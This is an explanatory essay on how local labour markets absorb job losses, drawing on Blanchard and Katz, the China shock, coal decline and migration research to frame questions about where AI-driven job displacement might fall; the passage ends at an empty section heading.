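# Geographic concentration of AI job displacement and the limits of regional adjustment

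## How a local job shock is supposed to be absorbed

Regional adjustment is the process by which a place absorbs a loss of jobs. Workers move away, change industry, accept lower pay or stop looking for work. Economists have mostly studied this process through factory closures and import competition, but AI raises similar questions about office work and other jobs concentrated in certain places. If AI displaces workers, the harm will depend on how many jobs are lost nationally, where they are lost and how well those places adjust.

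### Local labour markets

Most people who lose a job look for the next one within reach of home. County lines don't mark that area well, because many people live in one county and work in another. In the 1980s the US Department of Agriculture therefore began to draw commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* describes the current method. For each pair of counties, statisticians add the commuters going in both directions and divide by the smaller county's workforce. If 1,500 people commute from a county with 10,000 workers to a neighbour with 100,000, and 500 commute the other way, the link between the two is 2,000 / 10,000, or 0.2. A computer joins the most strongly linked counties first and stops when the average link between the remaining groups drops below about 0.023.

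The 1990 map has 741 commuting zones and the preliminary 2020 map has 592. Some groupings are odd, such as the 2020 zone that combines San Diego with three counties near Lake Tahoe, roughly nine hours away by car. Still, a commuting zone approximates the set of jobs a displaced worker could take much better than a county or state does.

### The ways a place adjusts

The standard account comes from Blanchard and Katz's *Regional Evolutions* (1992), a study of US states over about four decades. They measured each state relative to the national average and assumed that any unexpected one-year change in its employment came from a change in employers' demand for workers. They then estimated what typically happened in the years after employment fell by 1%.

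Migration absorbed most of the shock. For every 100 jobs that a state lost, about 30 more people were unemployed in the first year and 5 had left the labour force. Blanchard and Katz attributed the other 65 to net migration out of the state. After five to seven years, migration accounted for the whole fall in employment. Net migration also depends on arrivals, so a state loses people relative to the rest of the country when fewer newcomers come. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2025), Foschi, House and colleagues separated arrivals from departures and found that a drop in arrivals was the larger part of the response. A shrinking population is therefore weak evidence that the workers who lost their jobs moved away.

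Workers can also stay and change industry, if another industry arrives. Blanchard and Katz's example is Lowell, Massachusetts, home of the computer maker Wang. Demand for minicomputers fell sharply, and unemployment in Lowell averaged 9.7% in 1991. In principle this made the city attractive to, say, a microcomputer firm, which could hire qualified people for less than a few years before. But workers without savings may have to leave before a new firm comes, and once they have left, the firm has less reason to come.

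Their model puts the race into a formula. Suppose demand for a state's labour drops by enough to cut wages 1% at the old level of employment. In the long run employment then ends up lower by

b / (a + d × b) percent,

where b is how quickly workers leave when wages fall, a is how quickly firms arrive when wages fall, and d is how much the wage has to drop for employers to take on 1% more workers. Set d to 1 for simplicity. If firms never respond, a is zero and employment falls by the full 1%. If firms and workers respond equally fast, it falls by half that. The same shock can therefore leave a lasting hole in one state and a modest dent in another.

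Lower pay should draw firms in. After a 1% loss of employment, manufacturing wages fell relative to the rest of the country by up to about 0.4% after six years, and they were slow to recover. This did not bring back many jobs. When Blanchard and Katz removed the effect of wages on employment from their estimates, employment settled 1.6% lower instead of 1.2%, which is not a large difference given how much textbooks emphasize this mechanism.

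House prices fell much further than wages, by about 2% over four to five years after a 1% employment shock. For people who stay, cheaper housing makes up for some of the lost pay. Wages fell by about 0.5%, but by only about 0.2% after Blanchard and Katz adjusted for local prices. Cheaper housing also discourages leaving, because renters gain less by moving and owners who expect prices to recover may wait rather than sell at a loss.

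Finally, some people stop looking for work. The unemployment rate leaves them out because it counts only people who are looking, but the employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age residents who have a job, still reflects their lack of work. Foote, Grosz and Stevens (2015), in *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, studied American counties after mass layoffs, which they identified as cases where more than 50 workers claimed unemployment insurance against one establishment within five weeks. Migration (fewer arrivals and more departures), retirement and enrolment in disability insurance together explained over half of the fall in a county's labour force, with migration contributing the most. The remainder, which they argue was mostly people who had stopped looking for work, grew in importance during and after the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

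### Why the finding was reassuring

Blanchard and Katz find that after a job shock, a state's employment falls for about four years, to 2% below its old path, and then settles permanently at around 1.3% below, while unemployment and wages return to normal. This is fairly good news for anyone who cares more about how workers fare than about the size of a state's economy. If a machinist laid off in Massachusetts has a job in Arizona five years later, the smaller Massachusetts economy is a sign that the adjustment worked. Foschi and colleagues spell out what this suggests for policy. Where workers relocate freely, governments can concentrate on the national business cycle, but where workers cannot, hard-hit places may need help of their own.

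Blanchard and Katz wrote that moving is an efficient response only if the costs and benefits to each worker and firm match those to society, and they gave several reasons to doubt that they do. Unemployed people who cannot borrow may have to leave when it would be better to wait. A state in a slump may raise taxes and so deter the firms it needs. Their averages also obscure what happens to some people. For example, an older worker who retires early after a layoff disappears from the estimates within seven years, because by then that person would have retired anyway.

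Another concern, raised by the economist Robert Hall when the paper came out, was that its main estimates rested on 13 annual observations per state, and that short samples make shocks look less persistent than they are.

Foschi and colleagues repeated the test with data from 1976 to 2021 and a better way of isolating changes in employers' demand. At state level, unemployment absorbed about 80% of the change in employment in the first year and population only 14%. After five years, population accounted for 61%. Blanchard and Katz's first-year figure for population was 65%, partly because they counted jobs rather than employed residents. When someone lost a second job, or a commuter lost a job, it looked as if a person had moved away. With household survey data, their first-year figure fell to 40%.

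The long-run finding mostly holds up, but it is less reassuring for commuting zones than for states. In commuting zones, population accounted for 57% of the change after five years and labour force participation for 34%, compared with 15% for participation at state level. Many people therefore neither moved nor found work. The China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American factory towns after 2000, later showed that adjustment could fail badly, and displaced workers had many reasons to stay put.

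### Two towns

To study a particular shock, researchers need a measure of how hard it hit each place. Local job losses won't do, since a town can also lose jobs because its main employer was badly run or because people left for the sunshine. The usual solution is a shift-share measure, which combines a town's mix of jobs before the shock with what then happened to each industry nationally. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (2024) gives the formula:

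z_i = Σ_k (s_ik × g_k)

Here s_ik is the share of town i's jobs that are in industry k, g_k is the national change in industry k, and Σ_k means adding up the results for all industries. In economist Timothy Bartik's well-known version, g_k is national employment growth. Studies of the China shock use the growth of Chinese imports. For AI, occupations can take the place of industries.

Millford and Weston are two hypothetical towns with 50,000 jobs each. One industry shrinks by 30% nationally while all others hold steady. That industry provides 20% of the jobs in Millford and 2% in Weston.

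- Millford: 0.20 × (−30%) = −6%, or 3,000 jobs
- Weston: 0.02 × (−30%) = −0.6%, or 300 jobs

Borusyak and colleagues describe two assumptions, either of which would justify reading these predictions as cause and effect. The first is that the national shifts are as good as random with respect to whatever else is happening in the towns. This requires many industries, because a handful of shifts can line up with something else by chance. The second is that towns with different job mixes would have followed similar trends without the shock.

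Suppose the predictions come true, and Millford's 3,000 displaced workers had each taken home $60,000 a year and spent half of it locally. The town's restaurants, hairdressers and dentists then lose $90 million a year in sales. If each job in those businesses depends on about $60,000 of sales, another 1,500 jobs go, bringing Millford's total loss to 4,500 jobs, or 9%. By the same arithmetic, Weston loses 450 jobs, or 0.9%. Unemployment benefits and lower tax bills reduce the loss. Barry Eichengreen, another commentator on Blanchard and Katz's paper, cited an estimate that federal taxes and transfers offset about a third of a regional decline.

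Real estimates are similar to or higher than the extra half a job I assumed Millford would lose for each original job lost. Economists call this effect the local multiplier, which van Dijk defines as the number of extra jobs in a city's nontradable sector (businesses such as bakeries, which sell mainly within the city) for each new job in its tradable sector (such as car manufacturing, which sells outside it). *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* estimates it at 1.02 for American cities. At that rate, Millford would lose about 6,060 jobs in all, or 12%. In *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, Bartik and Sotherland (2019) instead divide total jobs by initial jobs, so a multiplier of 2 means one extra job for each initial job. Their companion brief, *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019), reports multipliers as high as 2.9 for high-tech jobs, but only in areas with far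 more high-tech clusters than average.

All of these estimates describe the arrival of jobs, and it is a guess that they apply equally well to job losses. Losses may have larger effects at first. Foschi and colleagues found that a negative shock moved state employment more than twice as much as a positive one in the first year, although the two effects converged within five years.

If Millford's 3,000 original losses were spread evenly over a country with 150 million jobs, one job in every 50,000 would disappear, and a town of Millford's size would lose a single job. The lost spending would still reduce other people's work slightly, but not enough to close a restaurant. The person who lost the job would compete with the usual number of applicants for the usual number of vacancies, whereas in Millford 4,500 people are looking at once and many of the vacancies they might have applied for have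 also disappeared.

Spreading job losses evenly does not always make them easier to absorb. If 3 million jobs went instead of 3,000, every town like Millford would lose 1,000, and moving would be pointless because other places would be just as badly off. Foschi and colleagues found signs of this on a smaller scale. Migration into a state depended about as much on job growth in the states it exchanges people with as on its own job growth, though the estimates were imprecise.

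### Relative and national effects

Most of the evidence on regional shocks comes from comparing places like Millford with places like Weston. After the second round, Millford's employment loss is 8.1 percentage points larger than Weston's, and its exposure was 5.4 points greater, so each point of exposure goes with 1.5 points of lost employment. This is a relative effect, meaning the difference a shock makes between more and less exposed regions. Multiplying 1.5 by every town's exposure and adding up the jobs can give the wrong national loss. In each row of the table, the towns suffer the same local losses as before, but another change also affects the national total.

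| What else happens | Millford | Weston | Gap (points) | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9.0% | −0.9% | 8.1 | −4,950 jobs |
| Cheaper goods raise spending, and jobs grow 6% everywhere | −3.0% | +5.1% | 8.1 | +1,050 jobs |
| A recession costs every town 2% | −11.0% | −2.9% | 8.1 | −6,950 jobs |
| 1,000 displaced Millford workers find new jobs in Weston | −9.0% | +1.1% | 10.1 | −3,950 jobs |

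A change that affects both towns equally does not alter the gap between them. The gap is 8.1 points whether the towns together gain a thousand jobs or lose nearly seven thousand. In the last row the gap is even more misleading, because it widens while the total loss shrinks. Workers who find jobs in Weston make Millford look worse by comparison, so a researcher who read the gap as damage would count those new jobs as further harm.

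Blanchard and Katz found that national movements accounted for about two thirds of the year-to-year variation in a state's employment, and they removed those movements by measuring states against the national average. This is a sensible way to study how regions adjust to local shocks, but estimating a national total requires other evidence, such as national data or a model of the whole economy. The estimate will depend on the assumptions behind that evidence about the second and third rows.

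In the discussion of Blanchard and Katz's paper, Robert Shiller argued that an oversupply of houses keeps people from moving away when demand for labour falls in absolute terms, but much less so when demand only grows more slowly than elsewhere. A town that adds 1% to its jobs each year while the country adds 3% is falling behind, but people who leave don't have to sell their homes in a market with more houses than households.

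## The China shock in American commuting zones

After 2000, competition from China tested whether migration absorbs local job losses in American factory towns. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, as its government opened the economy to private and foreign firms and took the country into the World Trade Organization in 2001. American makers of furniture, textiles and home electronics struggled to compete. Most economists expected the harm to spread thinly. If a laid-off furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, could move to Houston or change occupations, the result would be slightly lower pay for similar workers everywhere.

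In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones that made the goods China was beginning to export with zones that made other things. They found that the harm stayed mostly in the more exposed zones, where factories cut jobs, other industries did not replace them, and few people left. The employment-to-population ratio there therefore fell by nearly as much as factory employment did.

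### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

The exposure measure is a shift-share measure like the one for Millford and Weston, with the growth of Chinese imports as the national shift. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, calculate it for 722 commuting zones as

exposure_i = 100 × Σ_k [ s_ik × ΔM_k / (Y_k + M_k − X_k) ]

As before, s_ik is industry k's share of zone i's jobs, here in 2000, and ΔM_k is the rise in American imports from China in that industry between 2000 and 2012. The denominator is the size of the American market in 2000, which is output Y plus imports M minus exports X. If Americans bought $50 billion of furniture in 2000 and yearly furniture imports from China then rose by $10 billion, the rise would equal 20% of the 2000 market. It would add 2 points to the exposure of a zone with 10% of its jobs in furniture, and 0.2 points where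 the share is 1%. Converted to a per-decade rate, the average zone's exposure was 0.89 points.

Imports from China can grow because Chinese factories get better or because Americans want to buy more. In a housing boom, for example, Americans buy more sofas, so imports from China and work at Hickory's factories both rise, and a simple comparison makes imports look harmless. To avoid this problem, Autor and his co-authors used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) to predict each American zone's exposure. Cheaper Chinese production leads Danes to buy more Chinese sofas, whereas an American housing boom does not. They then estimated the effect on jobs from the predicted part of exposure alone. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

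The instrument would still give misleading estimates if tastes or technology changed in the same way across all the rich countries at once. It has held up reasonably well, since in most tests later import growth is not correlated with job trends from before the shock. The regressions also control for the share of each zone's jobs in manufacturing, so in effect they compare places with equally large factory sectors that made different things.

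### The results up to 2019

The 2013 paper could not show whether the damage was temporary, because Chinese imports were still growing. China's share of American manufacturing imports levelled off after 2010, going from 23.4% that year to 23.6% in 2018, so the 2021 follow-up could examine exposed zones nine years after the shock stopped getting worse.

Factory employment had not recovered by 2019. For each point of exposure, the number of manufacturing jobs per 100 working-age residents was 1.45 lower by 2007, 1.90 lower by 2015 and 1.79 lower by 2019. Multiplying the last figure by the average exposure of 0.89 gives a fall of 1.59 percentage points. Household surveys, which count employed people instead of jobs, give 1.49. The headline figure of 1.54 is the midpoint, or 55% of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to population over the period.

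Most of the drop in manufacturing employment became a drop in total employment. The drop in total employment was 97% as large as the drop in manufacturing employment in the job counts and 74% as large in the surveys, which Autor and colleagues summarise as 86%. Population fell clearly only among immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39.

The 55% is a relative effect scaled up to a national total, assuming that a zone with no exposure neither lost nor gained anything from Chinese imports. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, a plain-language essay by the same economists published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, attributes about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to China, or 1.5 to 2 million jobs. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the quarter refers to the number of jobs up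 to 2007 and the 55% to jobs per working-age resident up to 2019.

### Hickory and Raleigh

North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43% of North Hickory's working-age residents worked in manufacturing and under 16% had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree.

Autor and colleagues split all the zones into two halves by their share of graduates. In the less educated half, each point of exposure lowered manufacturing employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47, so employment outside manufacturing fell too, as the local multiplier would predict. The working-age population did not fall in response. In the more educated half, total employment relative to population eventually rose, and the early loss of income had faded by 2016. The working-age population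 of these zones fell by about 9% per point of exposure, and the departure of workers raised the employment ratio more than new jobs did.

Zones that depended on a narrow set of industries also seem to have fared worse than zones with more diverse industries, but for most outcomes the difference was not statistically significant.

Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods to the United States grew quickly between 1975 and 1985, but researchers later found no effect on employment rates in the commuting zones that competed with these imports. Those zones had relatively high incomes, many college graduates and many patents. The zones that competed with Chinese imports had few of these advantages.

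### A recovery by other people

Jobs eventually came back to exposed zones. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked state unemployment insurance wage records to census and tax records to follow nearly every private-sector employee in 43 states across employers and commuting zones from 2000 to 2019. They report results for a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. About 36% of manufacturing workers lived in places at least that exposed.

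For every 100 working-age residents in 2000, such a zone had lost 0.8 factory jobs by 2010, relative to the average zone, and 1.4 by 2019, or about one manufacturing job in seven. Other sectors had added only 0.5 jobs by 2010 but 3.5 by 2019. Total employment was 2.1 jobs higher by 2019, and all of that gain came after 2010.

Even so, the employment-to-population ratio was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and still about 1 point lower in 2019, although the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. This ratio can fall while employment rises if the population grows faster than the number of jobs. For example, if a town where 70,000 of 100,000 working-age adults have jobs adds 2,100 jobs and 4,500 working-age adults, the ratio falls from 70% to 69%.

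The register data show who took the new jobs and who didn't:

| Source of the change in employment, 2000–2019 | Jobs per 100 working-age residents in 2000 |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000, entering factory work | −0.75 |
| People under 18 in 2000, entering other work | +2.43 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who later found one | +1.04 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
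| Fewer workers leaving for other zones | +0.29 |

These add up to 2.0, and the remaining 0.1 comes from workers who turned 65 and from rounding. Former factory workers who moved into other local sectors do not change the total, and they numbered only 0.2 per 100 residents, compared with 1.4 lost factory jobs. Manufacturing shrank mostly because young people stopped entering it.

The newcomers were disproportionately women, college graduates, native-born Hispanics and immigrants. Many of the adults in the third row were immigrants in their first American job. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops and restaurants. The new jobs generally paid less than the ones they replaced. Over 80% of the lost factory jobs had paid wages in the middle or top third of American earnings, while 62% of the net gain in employment was in the bottom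 third.

Autor and colleagues suggest, but do not test, an explanation for how a place can recover without its original workers. Factory workers who stay put grow old there. When they retire, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money, much of which pays for clinics, pharmacies and nursing homes. Younger and more mobile people move in to do that work, and their children need teachers. In their Equitable Growth essay, the same researchers add that rents were low and commercial property was easy to find. In Blanchard and Katz's account, a state's economy could shrink permanently while its workers found jobs elsewhere. In the commuting zones hit by the China shock, the local economy grew back, but many former factory workers were still living there on lower pay.

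### The factory workers of 2000

*Places versus people* follows everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000 until age 65. In a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, nearly 1 fewer in every 100 of these workers had a job by 2010 than would have otherwise. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, so the lasting harm came more from the jobs workers ended up in than from being out of work. Compared with those in less exposed places, 1.2 fewer in every 100 were still in a local factory, 1.6 fewer worked in another commuting zone, and 2.5 more worked in another local sector.

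That last number is consistent with the finding that former factory workers filled hardly any of the new jobs. Only about 10.6% of working-age adults worked in manufacturing in 2000, so 2.5 in every 100 factory workers is about 0.26 in every 100 adults, compared with the 3.5 that other sectors added.

How badly workers fared depended heavily on their pay in 2000. Autor and colleagues sort workers into thirds of the national earnings distribution and track their moves between thirds.

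- Factory workers who started in the bottom third saw a sharp fall in employment. The main reason was that fewer of them ever reached a top-third job.
- Those in the middle third were also less likely to be employed, less likely to move up and more likely to fall to the bottom. Most of the lost upward movement was among people who kept factory jobs in the same zone, so a worker did not have to be laid off to lose from the shock.
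- Those in the top third lost ground for about ten years and had nearly caught up by 2019, mostly by getting back into top-third jobs.

These results track moves between pay bands, so they miss pay cuts within a band. Workers who began in factories that paid unusually well for their skills had regained their employment rate by 2019, but more of them were now in lower-paying industries.

### Income, families and health

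Lower employment reduced local incomes. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer in the years just before 2019. Within exposed zones, the bottom 40% of earners lost the largest share of their pay, and men lost more than women.

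Government payments rose but replaced little of the lost income. Most of the increase came through Social Security and Medicare, which go mostly to people who have retired or qualify as disabled. Spending on programmes for poor households barely rose. Autor and colleagues suggest that employment may have stayed low for so long partly because the extra help went mainly to people who had stopped working.

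The effects reached well beyond work. House values fell in exposed zones, which cut property tax revenue and funding for public services. Marriage rates fell, more children lived with a single parent or in poverty, and more people died from drug and alcohol abuse, especially young men. Most of this evidence stops in 2007, and Autor and colleagues list among the unanswered questions whether the health effects lasted and how growing up in these places affected children.

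### Coal and other local shocks

To check whether the China shock has general lessons or was a freak event, Autor and colleagues applied similar methods to the collapse of coal mining. American coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In zones that depended on coal, employment relative to population fell throughout this period and was still lower in 2006, 26 years after the decline began. Pay per worker was still lower in 2019. The working-age population hardly responded until well after 2000.

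Coal towns adjusted about as badly as factory towns, but the coal shock was far smaller nationally. Only 258 commuting zones had any coal jobs in 1980. Coal's decline reduced the employment rate of the average American zone by about 0.04 points per decade, while the China shock reduced it by 1.55 points over 18 years.

Recovery from the Great Recession was better but still incomplete. By 2016 the gap in employment rates between harder-hit and other zones had shrunk to less than a third of its 2009 size, and from 2016 on the harder-hit zones gained people faster. Their employment rates were still lower in 2019, perhaps partly because the recession had ended a construction boom that could not have lasted.

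Others argue that the China shock barely mattered because the American economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every year, or because machines would have closed the same factories sooner or later. Critics reply that neither argument accounts for how concentrated the losses were in place and time. They add that the places exposed to Chinese imports were mostly not the ones exposed to automation, and that there was no obvious burst of technological change after 2001.

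### Did service jobs make up the difference?

The most direct challenge to these results concerns jobs outside manufacturing. In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records of individual workplaces and the firms that own them. They agree that Chinese imports destroyed many factory jobs, but find that gains in service jobs offset those losses on average between 1997 and 2007.

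About 40% of the manufacturing job loss came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity, for example from making goods to research, management or wholesale. In the statistics, every job at such a workplace leaves manufacturing, although many of the people keep working there. The closure of whole firms accounted for another quarter, and most of the rest came from firms downsizing.

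Estimates of how far other sectors made up for the factory jobs range from almost nothing to more than double:

| Study | Period | Jobs relative to | Share of factory losses offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues (2021), job counts | 2001–2019 | current working-age residents | about 3% |
| Autor and colleagues (2021), household surveys | 2000–2018 | current working-age residents | about 26% |
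| Autor and colleagues (2025) | 2000–2010 | working-age residents in 2000 | about 60% |
| Autor and colleagues (2025) | 2000–2019 | working-age residents in 2000 | about 250% |
| Bloom and colleagues (2024) | 1997–2007 | not stated here | about 100% |

The 2021 estimates are low partly because they count jobs per current resident. If a zone gains both people and service jobs, that ratio may not change, whereas the 2025 method counts every added job. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the population estimates also differ. In the 2021 estimates, the working-age population of exposed zones fell, if it changed at all. In the 2025 estimates, it grew by about 5% per standard deviation of exposure, or 3% with controls for earlier population patterns. The 2021 estimates control for many more features of each zone, such as its share of graduates and immigrants, but it is unclear how much of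 the difference this explains.

Bloom and colleagues trace their own difference from the earlier work to three choices.

- They classify industries with the codes that American statisticians adopted in 1997. The earlier studies used an older system, and many of its categories do not match the new ones.
- They divide import growth by the size of the American market, where the 2013 paper divided by the number of workers. The 2021 paper already used market size, so this cannot be why its results differ.
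- They start in 1997 instead of 2000, which takes in firms that acted before China joined the World Trade Organization, and they stop before the Great Recession.

They do not call any of the alternatives wrong. If reasonable choices like these can move the average effect on service jobs from zero to a full offset, that average is not very reliable.

Both teams find a difference between educated and less educated places, so that result is more solid. Bloom and colleagues report that service gains clearly exceeded factory losses in zones with many graduates, including much of the West Coast and most large cities. In zones with few graduates and many factories, the gains barely offset the losses. Job growth in the two groups differed by about one percentage point a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that the China shock explains half of that gap. Autor and colleagues, replying in 2021 to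 an earlier draft, confirmed the difference between places but not the average gain in service jobs.

Another reply, based on the 2025 register data, is that new service jobs did little for the people who lost factory jobs. A firm may close a plant in the South and hire designers and managers in a large city. The data are also hard to reconcile with the finding on workplaces that switched activity. Employees of such workplaces would count as having moved out of manufacturing, yet moves of that kind explain only about 14% of the factory jobs lost by 2019. One possible reason is that many people who were at a switched workplace in 2007 would have retired or left by 2019.

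### Cheaper goods and the national total

Chinese imports also lowered prices for people who had never worked in a factory. Economists who model the whole American economy estimate the average gain from trade with China at about 0.2% of income. Jaravel and Sager estimated the effect on consumer prices directly and found a much larger benefit, equivalent to prices about 1.25% lower at the average level of exposure.

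Autor and colleagues use these figures to estimate how many zones ended up worse off in absolute terms. They add the same gain to each zone's estimated change in income relative to the national average. With a gain of 0.22%, 223 zones with a third of the population were worse off. If the gain was twice as large, the number falls to 173 zones with 16% of the population. With Jaravel and Sager's price effect, it falls to 82 zones with about 6% of the population.

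The method assumes that, apart from the added gain, the shock left average income in the country unchanged, which comparing regions cannot establish. Comparing regions also misses harm or benefit that spreads from one zone to another, though estimates that include the exposure of nearby zones show little sign of such spillovers. The models can produce a national total, but the most closely comparable one predicts differences in income across zones only about a quarter as large as those estimated from the regional comparison.

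Even the 6% rests on average incomes for whole zones, so it leaves out people who lost in zones that gained.

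## Why few displaced workers moved

Most factory workers hurt by Chinese imports stayed where they were, although Blanchard and Katz's account implied that many would leave. Economists have several explanations, which call for different remedies. A relocation grant might help workers who can't afford to move, but if other places are doing just as badly, it would pay for moves that leave workers no better off.

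### The cost of moving

A worker who moves bears most of the cost at once but gets the benefit over the rest of a career. Suppose a job elsewhere pays $5,000 a year more. With future income discounted at 4% a year, that raise is worth about $93,000 to a 30-year-old who will work until 65, but only about $41,000 to a 55-year-old. If moving costs $60,000 in money and disruption, only the younger worker gains by moving.

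Kennan and Walker (2011), in *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions*, estimated this cost from the histories of young American men. In their model, a man chooses repeatedly among many places to live, mainly according to the income he expects in each. Men in the data moved rarely, even when they could have earned more elsewhere, so the implied cost was about $312,000 in 2010 dollars for the average mover. Moving expenses are much lower than that, so most of the figure must reflect how much people dislike leaving. The figure is also for a move to an arbitrary place at an arbitrary time. People who actually move usually have a good reason to go, and their costs are far lower.

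Foschi and colleagues found that the population response to state job shocks was largest among people aged 25 to 39.

### Cheap housing and local ties

Less educated workers are less likely than graduates to move when local jobs disappear. Matthew Notowidigdo argues that this is partly because they lose less by staying. According to Foote and colleagues' summary of his work, housing gets cheaper and spending on public assistance rises after a local slump, and both matter more to people on low pay.

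If local pay falls by 5% and rents by 10%, a renter who earns $30,000 and pays $12,000 in rent loses $1,500 in pay and saves $1,200 in rent, a net loss of 1% of income. A renter who earns $100,000 and pays $20,000 in rent loses $5,000 and saves $2,000, a net loss of 3%. The higher earner has more reason to leave, even if moving costs both of them the same.

The housing part of this argument fits the China shock better than the public assistance part does, because house values fell in exposed zones while spending on programmes for poor households barely rose.

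Many people also want to live near where they grew up. The Institute for Family Studies' *Who Moves Where* reports a study by the Census Bureau and Harvard researchers that found about 70% of 26-year-olds still live in the commuting zone where they grew up, and 80% live within 100 miles of it. Zabek argues in *Local Ties in Spatial Equilibrium* that such ties make the population of a declining place respond less when the local economy worsens further. Few outsiders want to move to a depressed town, so most of its residents were born there, and they are the people least willing to leave. When wages fall again, the population hardly changes and the residents earn less.

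*A Shock by Any Other Name?* (Bassler, Rinz and colleagues, 2026), which uses federal tax records to measure yearly moves between commuting zones, provides some evidence for this. Arrivals responded less to local job growth where more residents had been born in the state. This pattern does not isolate the effect of ties, since places with many locally born residents differ in other ways too. A cleaner test needs an event that forces people out regardless of their attachments, such as the 1973 volcanic eruption on Iceland's Westman Islands.

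### Shocks that hit several places at once

Workers may also stay because the places they would move to are in the same trouble. A furniture worker from Hickory who wanted to stay in the trade would have found other furniture towns losing orders to the same Chinese factories.

Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, show that this can mislead researchers as well. The usual study relates each place's population growth to the shock in that place alone, and many such studies find little or no effect. In their model, what matters is roughly the difference between the shock at home and the shocks elsewhere:

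change in population ≈ m × (shock at home − average shock in likely destinations)

How many people leave a region depends on how much further demand for labour falls there than in the places they might move to, averaged with more weight on the places where residents usually go. If demand falls by 6% at home and by 5% in the likely destinations, the difference is only 1 point, so few people leave even if they would readily move for a larger difference. A researcher who looks only at the 6% will conclude that workers are immobile.

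The problem gets worse when workers find it hard to change industry, because they then face their industry's shock wherever they live. When Borusyak and his co-authors simulated national industry shocks using employment records from Brazil, the usual method missed about half of the resulting movement of workers. They add that the problem is much smaller in studies of wages when the estimated effect on population is close to zero. The evidence that exposed zones lost income can therefore be sound even if the evidence on migration is not. However, they list Notowidigdo's study among those likely to have a similar problem.

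The size of the error in American data remains unclear. When Foschi and colleagues accounted for job growth in each state's usual migration partners, migration's share of the adjustment after five years rose only from 61% to 67%. States' shocks were correlated with those of their partners, but the partners' shocks varied only about a sixth as much. The correction covered only states and ignored the cost of changing industry. In published comments on their work, Kovak suggested trying it on smaller areas, since neighbouring commuting zones tend to resemble each other more than neighbouring states do. Bassler and colleagues included shocks in other commuting zones, weighted by earlier migration. Most of these shocks' effects were statistically insignificant, and several had the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

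### Small job markets

The number of similar jobs nearby affects how much a worker loses from a layoff. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, followed 423,000 American workers who lost their jobs when 120,000 firms closed between 2011 and 2017. They define a job market as one industry in one commuting zone, so hospitals in Boston are one market and airlines in Boston another. Able workers may prefer big cities, which would make big markets look better than they are, so Moretti and Yi compare workers in the same commuting zone whose industries differ in size there. Workers in large and small markets had similar employment and earnings before the closures, but these diverged afterwards. The table compares a market at the 90th percentile of size with one at the 10th.

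| Difference, large market minus small market | High school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Found a job within a year | +7.3 points | +10.7 points |
| Change in earnings after a year | +7.0% | +19.0% |
| Moved to another commuting zone | −22.4 points | −24.9 points |
| New job lasted more than a year (among those who found one) | +5.0 points | +10.0 points |

As the third row shows, workers from small markets moved much more often, because staying meant a longer search or a worse job. Moretti and Yi call a large market a form of insurance, and it helps people with specialised skills, such as surgeons and pilots, the most. But it only protects against the failure of one employer. If every hospital in Boston cut staff at once, a surgeon there would gain little from living near so many hospitals.

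A worker can also do well in a small industry if other local jobs need the same skills. Macaluso (2023), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, measures this with O*NET, a US database that rates the skills each occupation requires. She takes the average gap between two occupations' skill ratings as the distance between them, and then computes

R_jc = Σ_k (ω_kc × d_jk)

where d_jk is the distance between occupations j and k, and ω_kc is the share of city c's jobs that are in occupation k. Say half of a city's jobs are at a distance of 0.2 from a production worker's job and the other half are at a distance of 1.0. The worker's score is 0.6. If only a tenth of the jobs are close, the score is 0.92, and the job is more "skill-remote". In Macaluso's example, production work is more skill-remote in San Diego, with its hospitals, university and chip designer, than in Charlotte,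 which has many transport and retail jobs.

Over the four years after a layoff, people whose last job was more skill-remote than the median earned about $10,000 less than other laid-off workers. Most of the gap came from lower hourly pay, and little came from differences in hours worked. The workers from more skill-remote jobs were also more likely to change occupation and to move to another city, where they tended to find work that was less remote from the other jobs available.

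The evidence from New Zealand is more mixed. Maré, Fabling and Hyslop (2023), in *Job Displacement and Local Employment Density*, studied firm closures and mass layoffs between 2005 and 2020. Workers displaced in areas with more jobs were less likely to find work again and more likely to leave the country, though those who did find work earned more. These results may differ from Moretti and Yi's because Maré and colleagues compared areas with many and few jobs, while Moretti and Yi compared industries within the same area. Maré and colleagues also describe an older case that fits the American results. When two meat-processing plants closed in the 1980s, workers did better at Whakatu, near a larger job market, than in the isolated town of Patea.

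### Employment after the Great Recession

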